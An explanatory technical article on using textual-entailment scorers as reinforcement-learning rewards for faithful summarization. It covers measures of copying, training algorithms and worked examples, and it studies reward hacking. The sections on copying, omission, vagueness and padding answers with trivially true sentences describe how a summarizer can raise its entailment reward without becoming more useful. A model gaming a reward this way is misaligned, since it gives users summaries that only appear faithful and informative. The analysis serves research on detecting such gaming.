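# Entailment-based rewards for faithful summarization and the drift toward copying the source

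## Faithful summaries, textual entailment and how copying is measured

Automatic summarization uses a computer to produce a short version of a longer text. Neural language models write fluent summaries, but these often contain details that the source does not support. One remedy is to train the summarizer by reinforcement learning, using a second model's estimate of whether the source supports the summary as the reward. A summarizer can get a high estimate by writing accurately, but also by copying sentences from the source, leaving out whatever might be wrong, or being so vague that the summary could hardly be false. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward goes up without the improvement it was meant to represent.

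### One source, four summaries

Take an invented news item:

> The council closed Mill Bridge in November after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. Repairs will cost about £400,000, and the bridge should reopen in March.

And four summaries of it:

- Copied: "The council closed Mill Bridge in November after engineers found cracks in two of its supports."
- Paraphrased: "Cracked supports have shut Mill Bridge, probably until spring."
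- Vague: "There is a problem with a bridge."
- Wrong: "The council closed Mill Bridge in March after engineers found cracks."

Summaries range from extractive, which reuse the source's wording, to abstractive, which use new wording, and most fall somewhere in between. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) sorts summary sentences by how much they copy: a whole source sentence, an unbroken piece of one, a sentence with some words deleted, or pieces of several sentences joined in their original order. For example, deleting words from a sentence about a capybara who lives in Las Vegas leaves "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers".

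Abstraction is valued mainly for readability, because fragments taken out of context often fit together badly. But rewording also gives a model more chances to make errors. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows three machine summaries of an article about a panda cub that made its debut on a live stream one Wednesday. The two that stay closer to the article's wording are correct. The most abstractive one incorrectly gives Wednesday as the day the cub was born.

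### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful when its source supports every statement in it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) define a hallucination as any span of text in a summary that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and statements that a reader could infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

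They call a hallucination intrinsic when it misuses material from the source and extrinsic when it brings in material from elsewhere. The wrong summary of the Mill Bridge item is intrinsic because every word in it comes from the source, but the source gives March as the month when the bridge should reopen. Real summarizers make this kind of mistake too. Durmus and colleagues quote an article about the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898, and died a few weeks after turning 117. A summarizer wrote that she "has died on March 5, 1898".

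A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, whether or not it is true. If Mill Bridge was built in 1894 and a summary mentions the year, the summary is true but unfaithful, because the news item gives no construction date. If the newspaper got the month of the closure wrong, a faithful summary that gives the month repeats the error. Maynez and colleagues were inclined to accept true additions when they improve a summary, and noted that researchers had reached no consensus on the point. However, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they examined were false as well as unsupported, which weakens the case for accepting additions, at least for the models of 2020.

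Papers use different names for faithfulness, meaning a summary's agreement with its input. Dreyer and colleagues call it "factuality", and "factual consistency" is another common name.

### Textual entailment

Textual entailment is a relation between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, that holds when someone who reads the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of detecting it. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set out this definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), which collects papers from a competition between programs for the task. The definition is deliberately informal. It relies on what people would typically infer and assumes common background knowledge. For example, a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's car factory entails that Peugeot makes cars.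 Entailment is also directional. "Guerrillas killed a peasant" entails "guerrillas killed a civilian", but not the reverse.

The competition's annotators had to answer no if any part of the hypothesis did not follow from the text, but they could answer yes if the inference was very probable rather than certain. For example, one text described a shootout in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Posadas. The annotators accepted that he died in 1993, even though he could in theory have died of his wounds the next year.

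Textual entailment differs from logical implication, and *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) explains why it has to. Logic is too loose in some cases. A statement that cannot be false follows logically from everything, so "Mill Bridge will reopen or it will not" would follow from any source. Logic is too strict in other cases. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically imply "There are Algerians in France", since borders can change, but any reader would draw that conclusion. The paper defines entailment by what a reader would be *justified* in inferring, which is slightly stricter than what readers do infer.

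If the source is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis, entailment is nearly the same as faithfulness, because every part of the summary has to follow from the source. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) base their training method on this similarity in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. The match is not exact, because people disagree about how much background knowledge a reader may bring to the source, and therefore about whether a summary can add true information that the source doesn't state.

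Of the four Mill Bridge summaries, only the wrong one fails the test. The copied and vague summaries pass, and so does the paraphrase if the reader knows that March falls in spring. Testing whether the source entails the summary does not measure informativeness, which is how much of what matters in the source the summary conveys. Testing whether the summary entails the source would not help, because a summary could then pass only by keeping everything in the source.

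An entailment scorer is a trained model that gives the probability that a source supports a summary or a sentence. Maynez and colleagues tested an early one against human judgments of faithfulness and found a rank correlation of 0.43. The ROUGE measures, which count the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference, reached 0.20 at best. The scorer's correlation is only moderate, but its training data consisted of pairs of single sentences and included no news articles with their summaries.

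### Measuring how much a summary copies

The usual measures come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries. Their procedure walks through the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run of words starting there that also occurs somewhere in the source. If there is one, the run becomes a shared fragment and the search resumes after it; if not, the word counts as new. Write S for the summary, |S| for its length in words, and |f| for the length of a fragment f. Then, summing over all the fragments:

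coverage = (1/|S|) Σ |f|

density = (1/|S|) Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in fragments. Density is the average length of the fragment each summary word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. In Grusky and colleagues' example, a ten-word summary contains one fragment of three words and one of four. Its coverage is 7/10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5.

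Density squares the length of each fragment, so it distinguishes copying a passage from sharing a vocabulary. A ten-word summary copied as a single fragment has a coverage of 1 and a density of 100/10 = 10. If all ten words occur in the source, but never two together in the same order, coverage is still 1 but density falls to 10/10 = 1. Words like "the" and "in" count as fragments too, so coverage can be fairly high without any copying.

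Two other common measures are the share of novel n-grams and the longest common subsequence. The first is the percentage of the summary's single words, word pairs or longer runs that do not occur in the source. The second is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the summary's length gives a ratio that detects copying even when small substitutions break it up. Dreyer and colleagues describe a fifteen-word sentence about a supreme court, copied except that "verdict" has become "decision" and "which" has become "that". The two swaps lower density from 15 to 3.9, but the longest common subsequence still includes 13 of the 15 words.

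For the Mill Bridge summaries, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the values are:

| Summary | Faithful? | Coverage | Density | New word pairs | Common subsequence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | yes | 1.00 | 16.0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | yes | 0.33 | 0.56 | 88% | 0.22 |
| Vague | yes | 0.14 | 0.14 | 100% | 0.14 |
| Wrong | no | 1.00 | 4.8 | 10% | 0.91 |

The wrong summary has the same coverage as the copied one, and the vague summary looks more abstractive than the paraphrase. Copying, faithfulness and informativeness are separate properties, so if a study reports only one or two of them, the others can get worse unnoticed.

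Density values from different papers are not directly comparable. Roit and colleagues find fragments with a matching routine from Python's standard library instead of the *Newsroom* procedure, and this routine keeps only matches that follow the source's order. In the Mill Bridge paraphrase, it would find "Mill Bridge" but miss "supports", lowering density from 0.56 to 0.44. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues follow Grusky and colleagues but describe density as the average length of the copied spans. Taken literally, that description would give 3.5 for the ten-word example, where the formula gives 2.5. The description in *Multi-News* (2019), a dataset of summaries that each cover several articles, agrees with the formula.

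*LANS* (2022), on Arabic news, mentions a slightly generalized version of density called "abstractivity", and *TrueTeacher* (2023) multiplies coverage and density into a combined score. Two systems can be compared safely when the same code measured both.

A newer measure, proposed by Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, counts only words inside verbatim matches of at least five words, and treats a sentence as copied if at least half its words are in such matches. This excludes chance overlap of common words. The measure still misses close paraphrases, as they acknowledge, and it would count the wrong Mill Bridge summary as copied, because six of its eleven words are in one long match. They also test answers to questions for vacuous sentences, which are those the question alone already supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

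### Three datasets and their flaws

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced the dataset now known as XSum to provide a task that does not favor extraction. It pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the article's introductory sentence, and the rest of the text serves as the source. This design is flawed because journalists put facts in the introduction that they do not always repeat in the rest of the article.

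Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check 500 of these reference summaries, and 76.9% contained something the article did not support. They counted only words that all three annotators had marked, so the real share may be higher. Roit and colleagues' raters judged 23.6% of a separate sample of 100 references faithful, close to the 23.1% in which Maynez and colleagues found no unsupported content. A model that imitates such references learns to add facts. A summary that keeps to the article will often resemble its reference less and so score lower on ROUGE.

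CNN/Daily Mail pairs articles from the two news sites with their bullet-point highlights, which serve as reference summaries. Grusky and colleagues found the dataset strongly biased toward extraction. Durmus and colleagues found that 12.4% of the single words in its references don't appear in the article, compared with 39.2% in XSum. For word pairs, the figures are 51% and 85%. The highlights therefore take most of their words from the article but often rearrange them, so "copied" is more accurate as a comparison with XSum than as a description of the highlights alone. Copying still does well on this dataset. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that their labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference highlights.

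Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit forum posts with summaries written by the posters. From about 3 million posts they kept 123,169, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Simple extraction does poorly on TL;DR, though trained summarizers still draw heavily on the post's vocabulary. Roit and colleagues measured coverage of 69% on XSum and 91% on TL;DR for summarizers trained only on reference summaries, and 95% when the TL;DR summarizer was applied to CNN/Daily Mail.

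Ladhak and colleagues avoided the news datasets XSum and CNN/Daily Mail because XSum's reference summaries contain claims the articles don't support, and CNN/Daily Mail's copy text from the articles. They used Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, and WikiHow, a set of how-to articles.

### Reinforcement learning of a text generator

Supervised learning trains a summarizer to predict reference summaries token by token. Reinforcement learning usually starts from this supervised model and can continue training it without references. The summarizer is then called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the source and the summary so far. In each round of training, the policy samples summaries from these probabilities and a reward function scores them. The training algorithm then makes the token choices that led to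 better-than-expected scores more likely and the others less likely.

Stiennon and colleagues give the policy a single score for the finished summary, with no indication of which words contributed to it. The score comes from a reward model trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons between summaries. Roit and colleagues replace that model with an existing entailment scorer, so they do not need to collect new human judgments for each task.

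## Turning an entailment score into a training reward

To use an entailment scorer as a reward, a researcher has to choose a premise, which need not be the source, and decide whether to score the summary as a whole or one sentence at a time. The training algorithm then uses the score to adjust the policy's token probabilities.

### The reference summary as premise

In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) trained a summarizer on CNN/Daily Mail with an entailment reward that uses the reference summary, rather than the article, as the premise. The scorer estimates the probability that the reference entails each sentence of the generated summary. The reward is the average of these probabilities, adjusted by a length factor, and training alternates it with other rewards.

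They assumed that an article entails its reference summary. If the reference entails a generated sentence, the article must entail it too, so they could use the much shorter reference as the premise. They also tried the full article, but it worked less well, probably because, they thought, entailment classifiers had not been trained on such long premises. Theirs was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of sentence pairs, and it classified 74.5% of MultiNLI's development examples correctly. The reward therefore contained errors even on text similar to the classifier's training data.

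The argument fails when the source does not support the reference. On XSum, where most references contain unsupported material, this reward would be higher for summaries that repeat that material. It would also be low for faithful statements that the reference leaves out. Suppose the reference for the Mill Bridge item is "Mill Bridge will stay shut until March." The sentence "Repairs will cost about £400,000" is faithful, but the reference does not entail it. The reward therefore combines faithfulness with agreement with the reference about what to include.

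Pasunuru and Bansal train with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm for this kind of learning. Each update has four steps:

1. The policy samples a summary.
2. The policy writes another summary by taking the most probable word every time.
3. The scorer gives a reward to each, r(sampled) and r(greedy).
4. The algorithm moves the policy's parameters in the direction (r(sampled) − r(greedy)) ∇ log p(sampled), where ∇ log p(sampled) is the direction that makes the sampled summary more probable.

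If the sampled summary scores 0.8 and the greedy one 0.6, the update has a weight of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, and the sampled summary becomes more probable. If the sampled summary scores only 0.5, the weight is −0.1 and it becomes less probable. Without the subtraction, even bad summaries would get a positive weight. The greedy summary's reward is called a self-critical baseline because it comes from the policy's own output. Pasunuru and Bansal also mix in the ordinary supervised loss to keep the text readable, and this loss needs reference summaries, as the reward does.

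### The source as premise

Long premises are not a problem when the source is a single sentence. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Ensure the Correctness of the Summary*, worked on Gigaword headlines and used the source sentence as the premise. Write e(x, y) for the scorer's estimate that source x entails candidate y, and y* for the reference. Their reward is

s = min{e(x, y), e(x, y*)}

Because of the minimum, once a candidate has as much support as the reference, more support doesn't increase its reward. In the main method, the candidates are random edits of the reference, not summaries generated by the policy. The algorithm gives more weight to edited versions with a high reward and trains the summarizer to reproduce them by supervised learning. Entailment therefore affects which edited references the summarizer imitates.

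In *AgreeSum*, Pang, Lelkes and colleagues (2021) wanted a summary that every article in a group supports. Each group has up to four articles about the same event. A classifier takes each article as a separate premise and returns 1 if the article entails the summary and −1 if it does not. The reward is the sum of these scores, so a summary that three of four articles entail gets 3 − 1 = 2. If they had joined the articles into one long premise, support from a single article would have been enough for a score of 1.

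No suitable dataset existed, so Pang and colleagues built one of 7,750 article-summary pairs, each judged by five annotators. A classifier trained on MultiNLI did poorly on these pairs and labeled most of them "not entailed". For the reward, the researchers trained a small version of the language model T5 on the annotators' majority answers. Because an entailment reward does nothing to encourage fluent writing, they alternated it with supervised training and added another classifier, which learned to tell generated summaries from human ones. The summarizer was trained to make that distinction difficult.

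### Reinforcement learning from entailment feedback

Roit and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with entailment feedback (RLEF). It uses the full source as the premise and the full summary as the hypothesis. The scorer is T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on ANLI, a dataset of entailment examples that people wrote to mislead existing models. The scorer outputs the character "1" for entailment and "0" otherwise, and the reward is the log of the probability it assigns to "1".

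The logarithm makes the reward most sensitive to changes at low probabilities, so the strongest pressure is against summaries to which the scorer gives a very low probability. A probability of 0.99 gives a reward of −0.01, 0.5 gives −0.69, and 0.01 gives −4.61. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 therefore raises the reward by 3.9, while going from 0.5 to 0.99 raises it by only 0.7.

The policy receives this reward only at the last token, the one that marks the end of the summary. Every token also has a term that compares the policy with the supervised model. For the n-th token, the reward is

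r(n) = (1 − α) · r_NLI(n) + α · r_KL(n)

where

r_NLI(n) = log P(entailment) at the last token, and 0 at every other token

r_KL(n) = log (π_SL(n) / π_RL(n))

Here π_SL(n) and π_RL(n) are the probabilities that the supervised model and the policy, respectively, give to the token. The second term is negative when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the supervised model does. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this term equals minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so it is called the KL penalty. α balances the two terms, and Roit and colleagues set it to 0.1 or 0.2 in their main models.

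If α = 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the supervised model to write a summary with an entailment probability of 0.9, that summary's token rewards add up to 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−3.00) = −0.39. A summary with an entailment probability of only 0.5 that both models are equally likely to write has a total of 0.9 × (−0.693) = −0.62, so the first summary still has the higher reward.

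The formula spreads the KL penalty over the tokens, but in practice Roit and colleagues sum it over the summary and apply it as a single penalty because they found this more stable.

Their algorithm is of a type called actor-critic. The actor is the policy. The critic is a value network, which reads the source and an unfinished summary and predicts the total reward still to come. Both start as copies of the supervised model, except that the value network's last layer outputs one number instead of token probabilities. For the first 5,000 steps only the value network trains, because bad predictions at the start could damage a policy that already works. After that, each round goes as follows:

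1. The policy samples summaries for a batch of sources.
2. The scorer computes the entailment reward, and the supervised model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each token, which measures how much better things turned out from that point than the value network had predicted.
4. It updates the policy, making tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, and updates the value network to make its predictions more accurate.

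This loop doesn't require reference summaries, so training can use articles that nobody has summarized. The scorer uses only the source and the generated text, and the KL penalty uses only the probabilities from the two models. References still matter indirectly because the supervised model learned from them. If it learned to add unsupported facts, the policy starts out doing the same, and the KL penalty penalizes moving away from that behavior.

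### Which words lowered the score?

The incorrect Mill Bridge summary has one wrong word, "March". An entailment scorer that classifies it correctly will give the whole summary a low probability without identifying the wrong word. The algorithm can't determine from this one sample whether to discourage "March", "council" or "cracks".

The model can learn the difference from many samples. Summaries that say the council closed the bridge in March will score badly, and those that say November will score well. The other words appear in both groups, so the updates to their probabilities roughly cancel.

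The value network can speed this up. If it has learned to predict a lower reward once "March" appears in the summary, its prediction falls at that word, and the word gets a negative advantage. Roit and colleagues calculate each token's advantage from the changes in prediction at that token and later ones. A change's weight shrinks by 5% with each token of distance, so a fall ten tokens later still counts for about 60%. Words shortly before the error therefore share some of the penalty.

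Some other scorers can locate errors directly by generating questions about a summary and checking whether the source gives the same answers. A wrong answer points to particular words, which the algorithm could then penalize. But generating questions and answers is slow, whereas an entailment scorer processes the source and summary only once. Roit and colleagues left it to the learning algorithm to determine which words lowered the score. Their summaries were mostly single sentences, which limited the number of words that could be responsible.

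### Scoring sentence by sentence

The problem grows with the length of the text. One unsupported sentence in ten is enough for the source not to entail the whole, so an answer with one error and an answer with nine could both fail. Pham and colleagues, who train models to answer questions from retrieved passages, score each sentence separately. Their scorer, a checker with 7 billion parameters, accepts a sentence if it puts the probability that the passages support it at 0.5 or more. The reward for an answer y is

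R(y) = (number of sentences accepted) / (number of sentences)

The checker splits long passages into chunks, scores each sentence against every chunk, and keeps the highest probability. A sentence that combines facts from two chunks may therefore fail even if the passages together support it.

Pham and colleagues use this reward with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. GRPO has no value network. Such a network is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make it accurate at every token when only the last one has a reward. GRPO instead has the policy write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. If μ is the mean reward in the group and σ the standard deviation, the advantage of answer i is

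A(i) = (R(i) − μ) / σ

and every token in the answer gets this advantage. In practice, a tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a question:

| Answer | Sentences | Accepted | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | +0.45 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.7, and the deviations from it are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, so the standard deviation is √(0.20/4) = 0.224. Dividing each deviation by 0.224 gives the advantages. The update makes everything in answers A and B more probable, including the sentence in B that the checker rejected. It makes everything in C and D less probable, including their five accepted sentences. Answer B has twice as many accepted sentences as A but a smaller advantage, because the reward is the share of sentences accepted,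 not the number.

Only differences between rewards within the group matter. Rewards of 0.73, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.67 would give the same four advantages, and four equal rewards would give advantages of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods because it compares each answer only with the others. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, so the penalty does not affect the advantages.

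The algorithm works with any reward. For example, *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses it with rewards for topic and length but no entailment score.

Since the checker already accepts or rejects each sentence, the advantage can also be calculated per sentence. Pham and colleagues test this by giving each accepted sentence a reward of 1 and each rejected sentence 0, then standardizing over all the sentences in the group. In the example, the checker accepts 11 of 17 sentences. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.48, so every accepted sentence gets an advantage of +0.74 and every rejected one −1.35, whichever answer it is in. The rejected sentence in B now becomes less probable, and the accepted sentences in C and D become more probable.

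### Narrower premises and secondary rewards

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), the premise for each sentence is the set of passages the model cites for it. A sentence gets a fixed positive reward if those passages together entail it, and a negative reward of the same size if they don't. Uncited passages don't count, even if they support the sentence.

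Each citation also gets its own reward, which is positive only if the cited passages together entail the sentence and this citation contributes to that. A citation contributes if its passage entails the sentence alone or if the other passages would not entail the sentence without it. Citing every available passage is therefore a poor strategy.

*MaxIM* (2026) makes consistency a secondary goal. Its summarizer keeps a running summary and updates it whenever new information arrives. Each update gets a reward for consistency and a larger one for sufficiency, which measures whether the summary keeps enough information. An S-shaped function bounds both rewards, so one very bad consistency score cannot outweigh everything else, as it could with RLEF's logarithm. A summary of the quality the policy produced before training gets a reward of zero, so that the total doesn't grow simply because there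 are more updates.

### Training on pairs instead of rewards

An entailment score can also guide training without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of summaries of the same source, with a label for which is better. A metric can supply the labels by scoring both summaries and marking the higher-scoring one as better.

For a summary y, let d(y) = log (π(y) / π₀(y)), where π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy of the model it started from. DPO minimizes

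loss = −log S(β · (d(better) − d(worse)))

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. At the start both values of d are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the better summary by 2 and lowers that of the worse one by 1. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log S(0.3) = 0.55. Because d measures change from the starting model, the formula has a role similar to that of the KL penalty.

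The scorer needs to run only once on each summary, before training begins. But the pairs usually come from the starting model, so the scorer never evaluates the new kinds of text the model begins to write during training. A label also discards the size of the difference between the two scores. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same label as scores of 0.99 and 0.01, although an imperfect scorer is much more likely to misrank the close pair. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson) keeps only pairs on which several metrics agree. Pham and colleagues also try DPO, ranking answers by the share of accepted sentences.

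### Comparing the designs

| Method | Premise | Unit scored | Use of reference summaries | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasunuru and Bansal | Reference summary | Sentence, then average | Reward and supervised loss | REINFORCE |
| Li and colleagues | Source sentence | Whole headline | Starting point for edits, and cap on reward | Weighted supervised learning |
| Pang and colleagues | Each article separately | Whole summary | Supervised loss and fluency classifier | Policy gradient |
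| Roit and colleagues | Full source | Whole summary | Supervised model only | Actor-critic |
| Pham and colleagues | Retrieved passages, in chunks | Sentence, then share | None | GRPO |
| Ye and colleagues | Source | Whole summary | None for the pairs | DPO |

When the source is the premise, the reward needs no references, but the scorer must handle long texts. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on new human labels, Roit and colleagues used a very large existing model, and Pham and colleagues divided the text into chunks. Scoring sentences separately gives more detailed feedback, but the scorer must run at least once per sentence instead of once for the whole text.

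The largest version of RLEF uses four models of about 11 billion parameters each: the policy, the value network, the supervised model and the scorer. One training run took about 17 hours on 64 Google TPU chips, or 1,088 chip-hours. Pham and colleagues' largest setup uses a 9-billion-parameter policy, a fixed copy of it for the KL penalty, and the checker. A run took about 3.5 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours. The chips, tasks and amount of training all differ, so the gap doesn't show how much compute GRPO alone saves. DPO needs only the policy and its fixed copy during training, and even the copy's probabilities can be computed in advance.

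## Why copying, omission and vagueness raise the reward

Roit and colleagues warned that training on entailment alone could produce summaries that copy heavily from the source or convey little. Both risks come from how entailment works, so they arise with any training algorithm.

### Copying

A text entails its own sentences, so copying one is the safest way to write a sentence that the source supports. A summarizer that uses its own words may get a name or a month wrong. Pham and colleagues work out what copying is worth when the reward is the share of sentences that the checker accepts. Suppose an answer has n sentences, n_c of them copied and n_a self-written. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts. It then accepts n_c s_c + n_a s_a sentences in all. Dividing by n, and writing ρ = n_c/n for the share of copied sentences, gives

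R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

Suppose the checker accepts 80% of the sentences the model writes itself and 97% of those it copies. If 20% of the sentences are copied, the reward is 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.834. If 80% are copied, the reward rises to 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.936, although the model's own writing is no better. To reach 0.936 while copying 20%, the model would have to cut the rejected share of its own sentences from 20% to about 7%.

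The formula is an identity, so it holds for any checker. Copying raises the reward when s_c is larger than s_a. Pham and colleagues measured gaps of 0.07 to 0.12 between the two in four models before training, with the smaller gap in the larger model of each family. The calculation simplifies by holding s_a fixed. If the model copies where it was most likely to make a mistake, s_a rises too, because the model writes only the easier sentences itself.

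Copying also raises a reward computed over the whole summary. If the sentence probabilities multiply, four sentences the model writes itself all pass with probability 0.80⁴ = 0.41, compared with 0.97⁴ = 0.89 for four copied sentences. Roit and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the reward, so copying raises it from −0.89 to −0.12.

There are exceptions to the rule that a text entails its own sentences, because a sentence can change its meaning when it loses its neighbors. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, give a small example. If the source is "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple", whether "He eats an apple" is faithful depends on who "he" is. They had annotators check 1,600 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, made by 16 systems that only extract text, and found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of them:

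| Problem | Share of summaries | Does the source still entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| A word like "he" or "that" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | no |
| It refers to nothing, or to more than one possible thing | 15.4% | yes |
| A connecting word or fragment attaches to the wrong statement | 1.1% | no |
| It has nothing to attach to | 10.7% | yes |
| The selection misleads in another way | 4.9% | yes |

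A system joined fragments of an article about trash on Mount Everest and made it seem that 200 climbers had died cleaning up the trash, when they had died trying to climb the mountain.

Only the problems marked "no" break entailment, and they affect at most 81 of the 1,600 summaries, or 5%. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that the source did not entail about 30% of abstractive summaries on the same dataset. The difference is probably smaller for newer summarizers, but copying was clearly safer. Even a perfect entailment scorer would not penalize the other problems, although they can mislead readers.

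Systems that took an article's first three sentences had the fewest problems, because those sentences usually belong together. A reward that penalizes broken references would therefore favor copying one continuous passage over combining important sentences from different parts of the article.

Scoring each sentence separately misses more of the errors that arise when supported claims are combined wrongly. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) describe a machine-written biography of Dick Hanley that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography scored 100% when its claims were checked one by one, even though it describes a person who never existed.

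### Omission

Suppose the source supports each claim in a summary with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A one-claim summary is then fully supported with probability 0.9, and a four-claim summary with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. If the scorer returns these probabilities, the logarithmic reward is −0.11 for one claim and −0.42 for four. The summarizer can therefore gain about 0.32 by leaving out three claims, however important they are.

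Real claims are not independent. A summarizer that confuses Mill Bridge with another bridge may also get the cost and the reopening date wrong. If four claims are always right or wrong together, all four pass with probability 0.90, the same as a single claim. If no two are ever wrong together, the probability is 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.60. Dependence changes how much the summarizer gains by leaving claims out, but four claims can never be more likely to pass than any one of them alone.

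Claims also differ in reliability. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that facts near the end of machine-written biographies were less accurate than those near the beginning. It suggests that early mistakes cause later ones, and that models have seen the facts that usually come first, such as nationality, more often in training. Training frequency matters less when the model is given the source. But if early mistakes also cause later ones in summaries, cutting the end of a summary raises the reward more than the calculation with equal probabilities suggests.

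When the reward is instead the share of supported sentences, leaving out the sentences least likely to be supported raises the expected reward. If five sentences have support probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.75, the expected reward is 0.90 for all five, 0.94 without the last, and 0.98 for the first sentence alone. Leaving sentences out gains nothing if they all have the same chance of support, because a chance of 0.9 each gives an expected reward of 0.9 for any number of sentences.

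Deleting an unsupported sentence makes a summary more faithful. In an example from Pham and colleagues, an answer with two supported sentences and one unsupported one has a reward of 2/3, and deleting the unsupported sentence raises it to 1. Correcting that sentence would also raise the reward to 1, but leaving the subject out is easier than finding the right fact.

A model can also raise the share of supported sentences by adding safe ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. If three of an answer's four sentences have support, adding four obvious ones raises the share from 3/4 to 7/8. This doesn't work when the reward is the probability that the source supports the whole summary, because adding a sentence can't make the others more likely to be supported.

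### Vagueness

A summarizer can also keep a claim but make it less specific. If statement H entails a weaker statement H′, then H′ is true whenever H is, so

P(H′ | source) ≥ P(H | source)

"Engineers found cracks in two of the bridge's supports" entails "Engineers found cracks", which entails "Engineers found damage". The source is at least as likely to support each weaker claim as the one before it. Weakening a claim can also remove an error. The source doesn't support "The council closed Mill Bridge in March", but it does support the sentence without "in March".

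In ordinary positive sentences, a broader term makes a weaker claim. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "All workers joined for a French dinner", which entails "All workers joined for a dinner". Negation reverses this. If the Mill Bridge item added that no lorries had crossed since October, it would follow that no heavy lorries had crossed, but not that no vehicles had.

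"Without", "if" and "every" have the same effect on the words they govern. "All workers joined" entails "All new workers joined", but not "All people joined". Two reversals cancel out, so "Not all new workers joined" entails "Not all workers joined". With "exactly", neither adding nor removing words guarantees entailment. For example, "Exactly one man ran quickly" does not entail "Exactly one man ran", because other men may have run slowly.

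In these exceptions, the source doesn't entail the broader wording, but it still entails a weaker claim. Under negation, a summarizer can weaken a claim by using a narrower term. The entailment models that Yanaka and colleagues tested did worse on the reversed cases than on the ordinary ones, so a similar scorer might still accept "no vehicles".

Weakening also reduces informativeness. Jiang and colleagues define the informativeness of a claim c as

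−log P(c | H)

where H is a set of statements that hold for almost anything in the domain. For biographies, H might include "this is a person" and "this person exists". In one of their examples, "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" can be weakened step by step to "Michael Collins was a pilot". Each version follows from the previous one, so it is at least as probable and no more informative.

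For the Mill Bridge item, suppose 90% of news items about a bridge report some problem with it, and one in 1,000 reports a closure in November because of cracks. The statement "There is a problem with a bridge" then has an informativeness of −log 0.9 = 0.11, and the statement reporting the closure has −log 0.001 = 6.9. The source entails both, so a perfect scorer would give them the same reward.

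### Precision without recall

In information retrieval, precision is the share of a system's results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that the system returns. For a summary, precision is the share of its claims that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's important facts that the summary includes.

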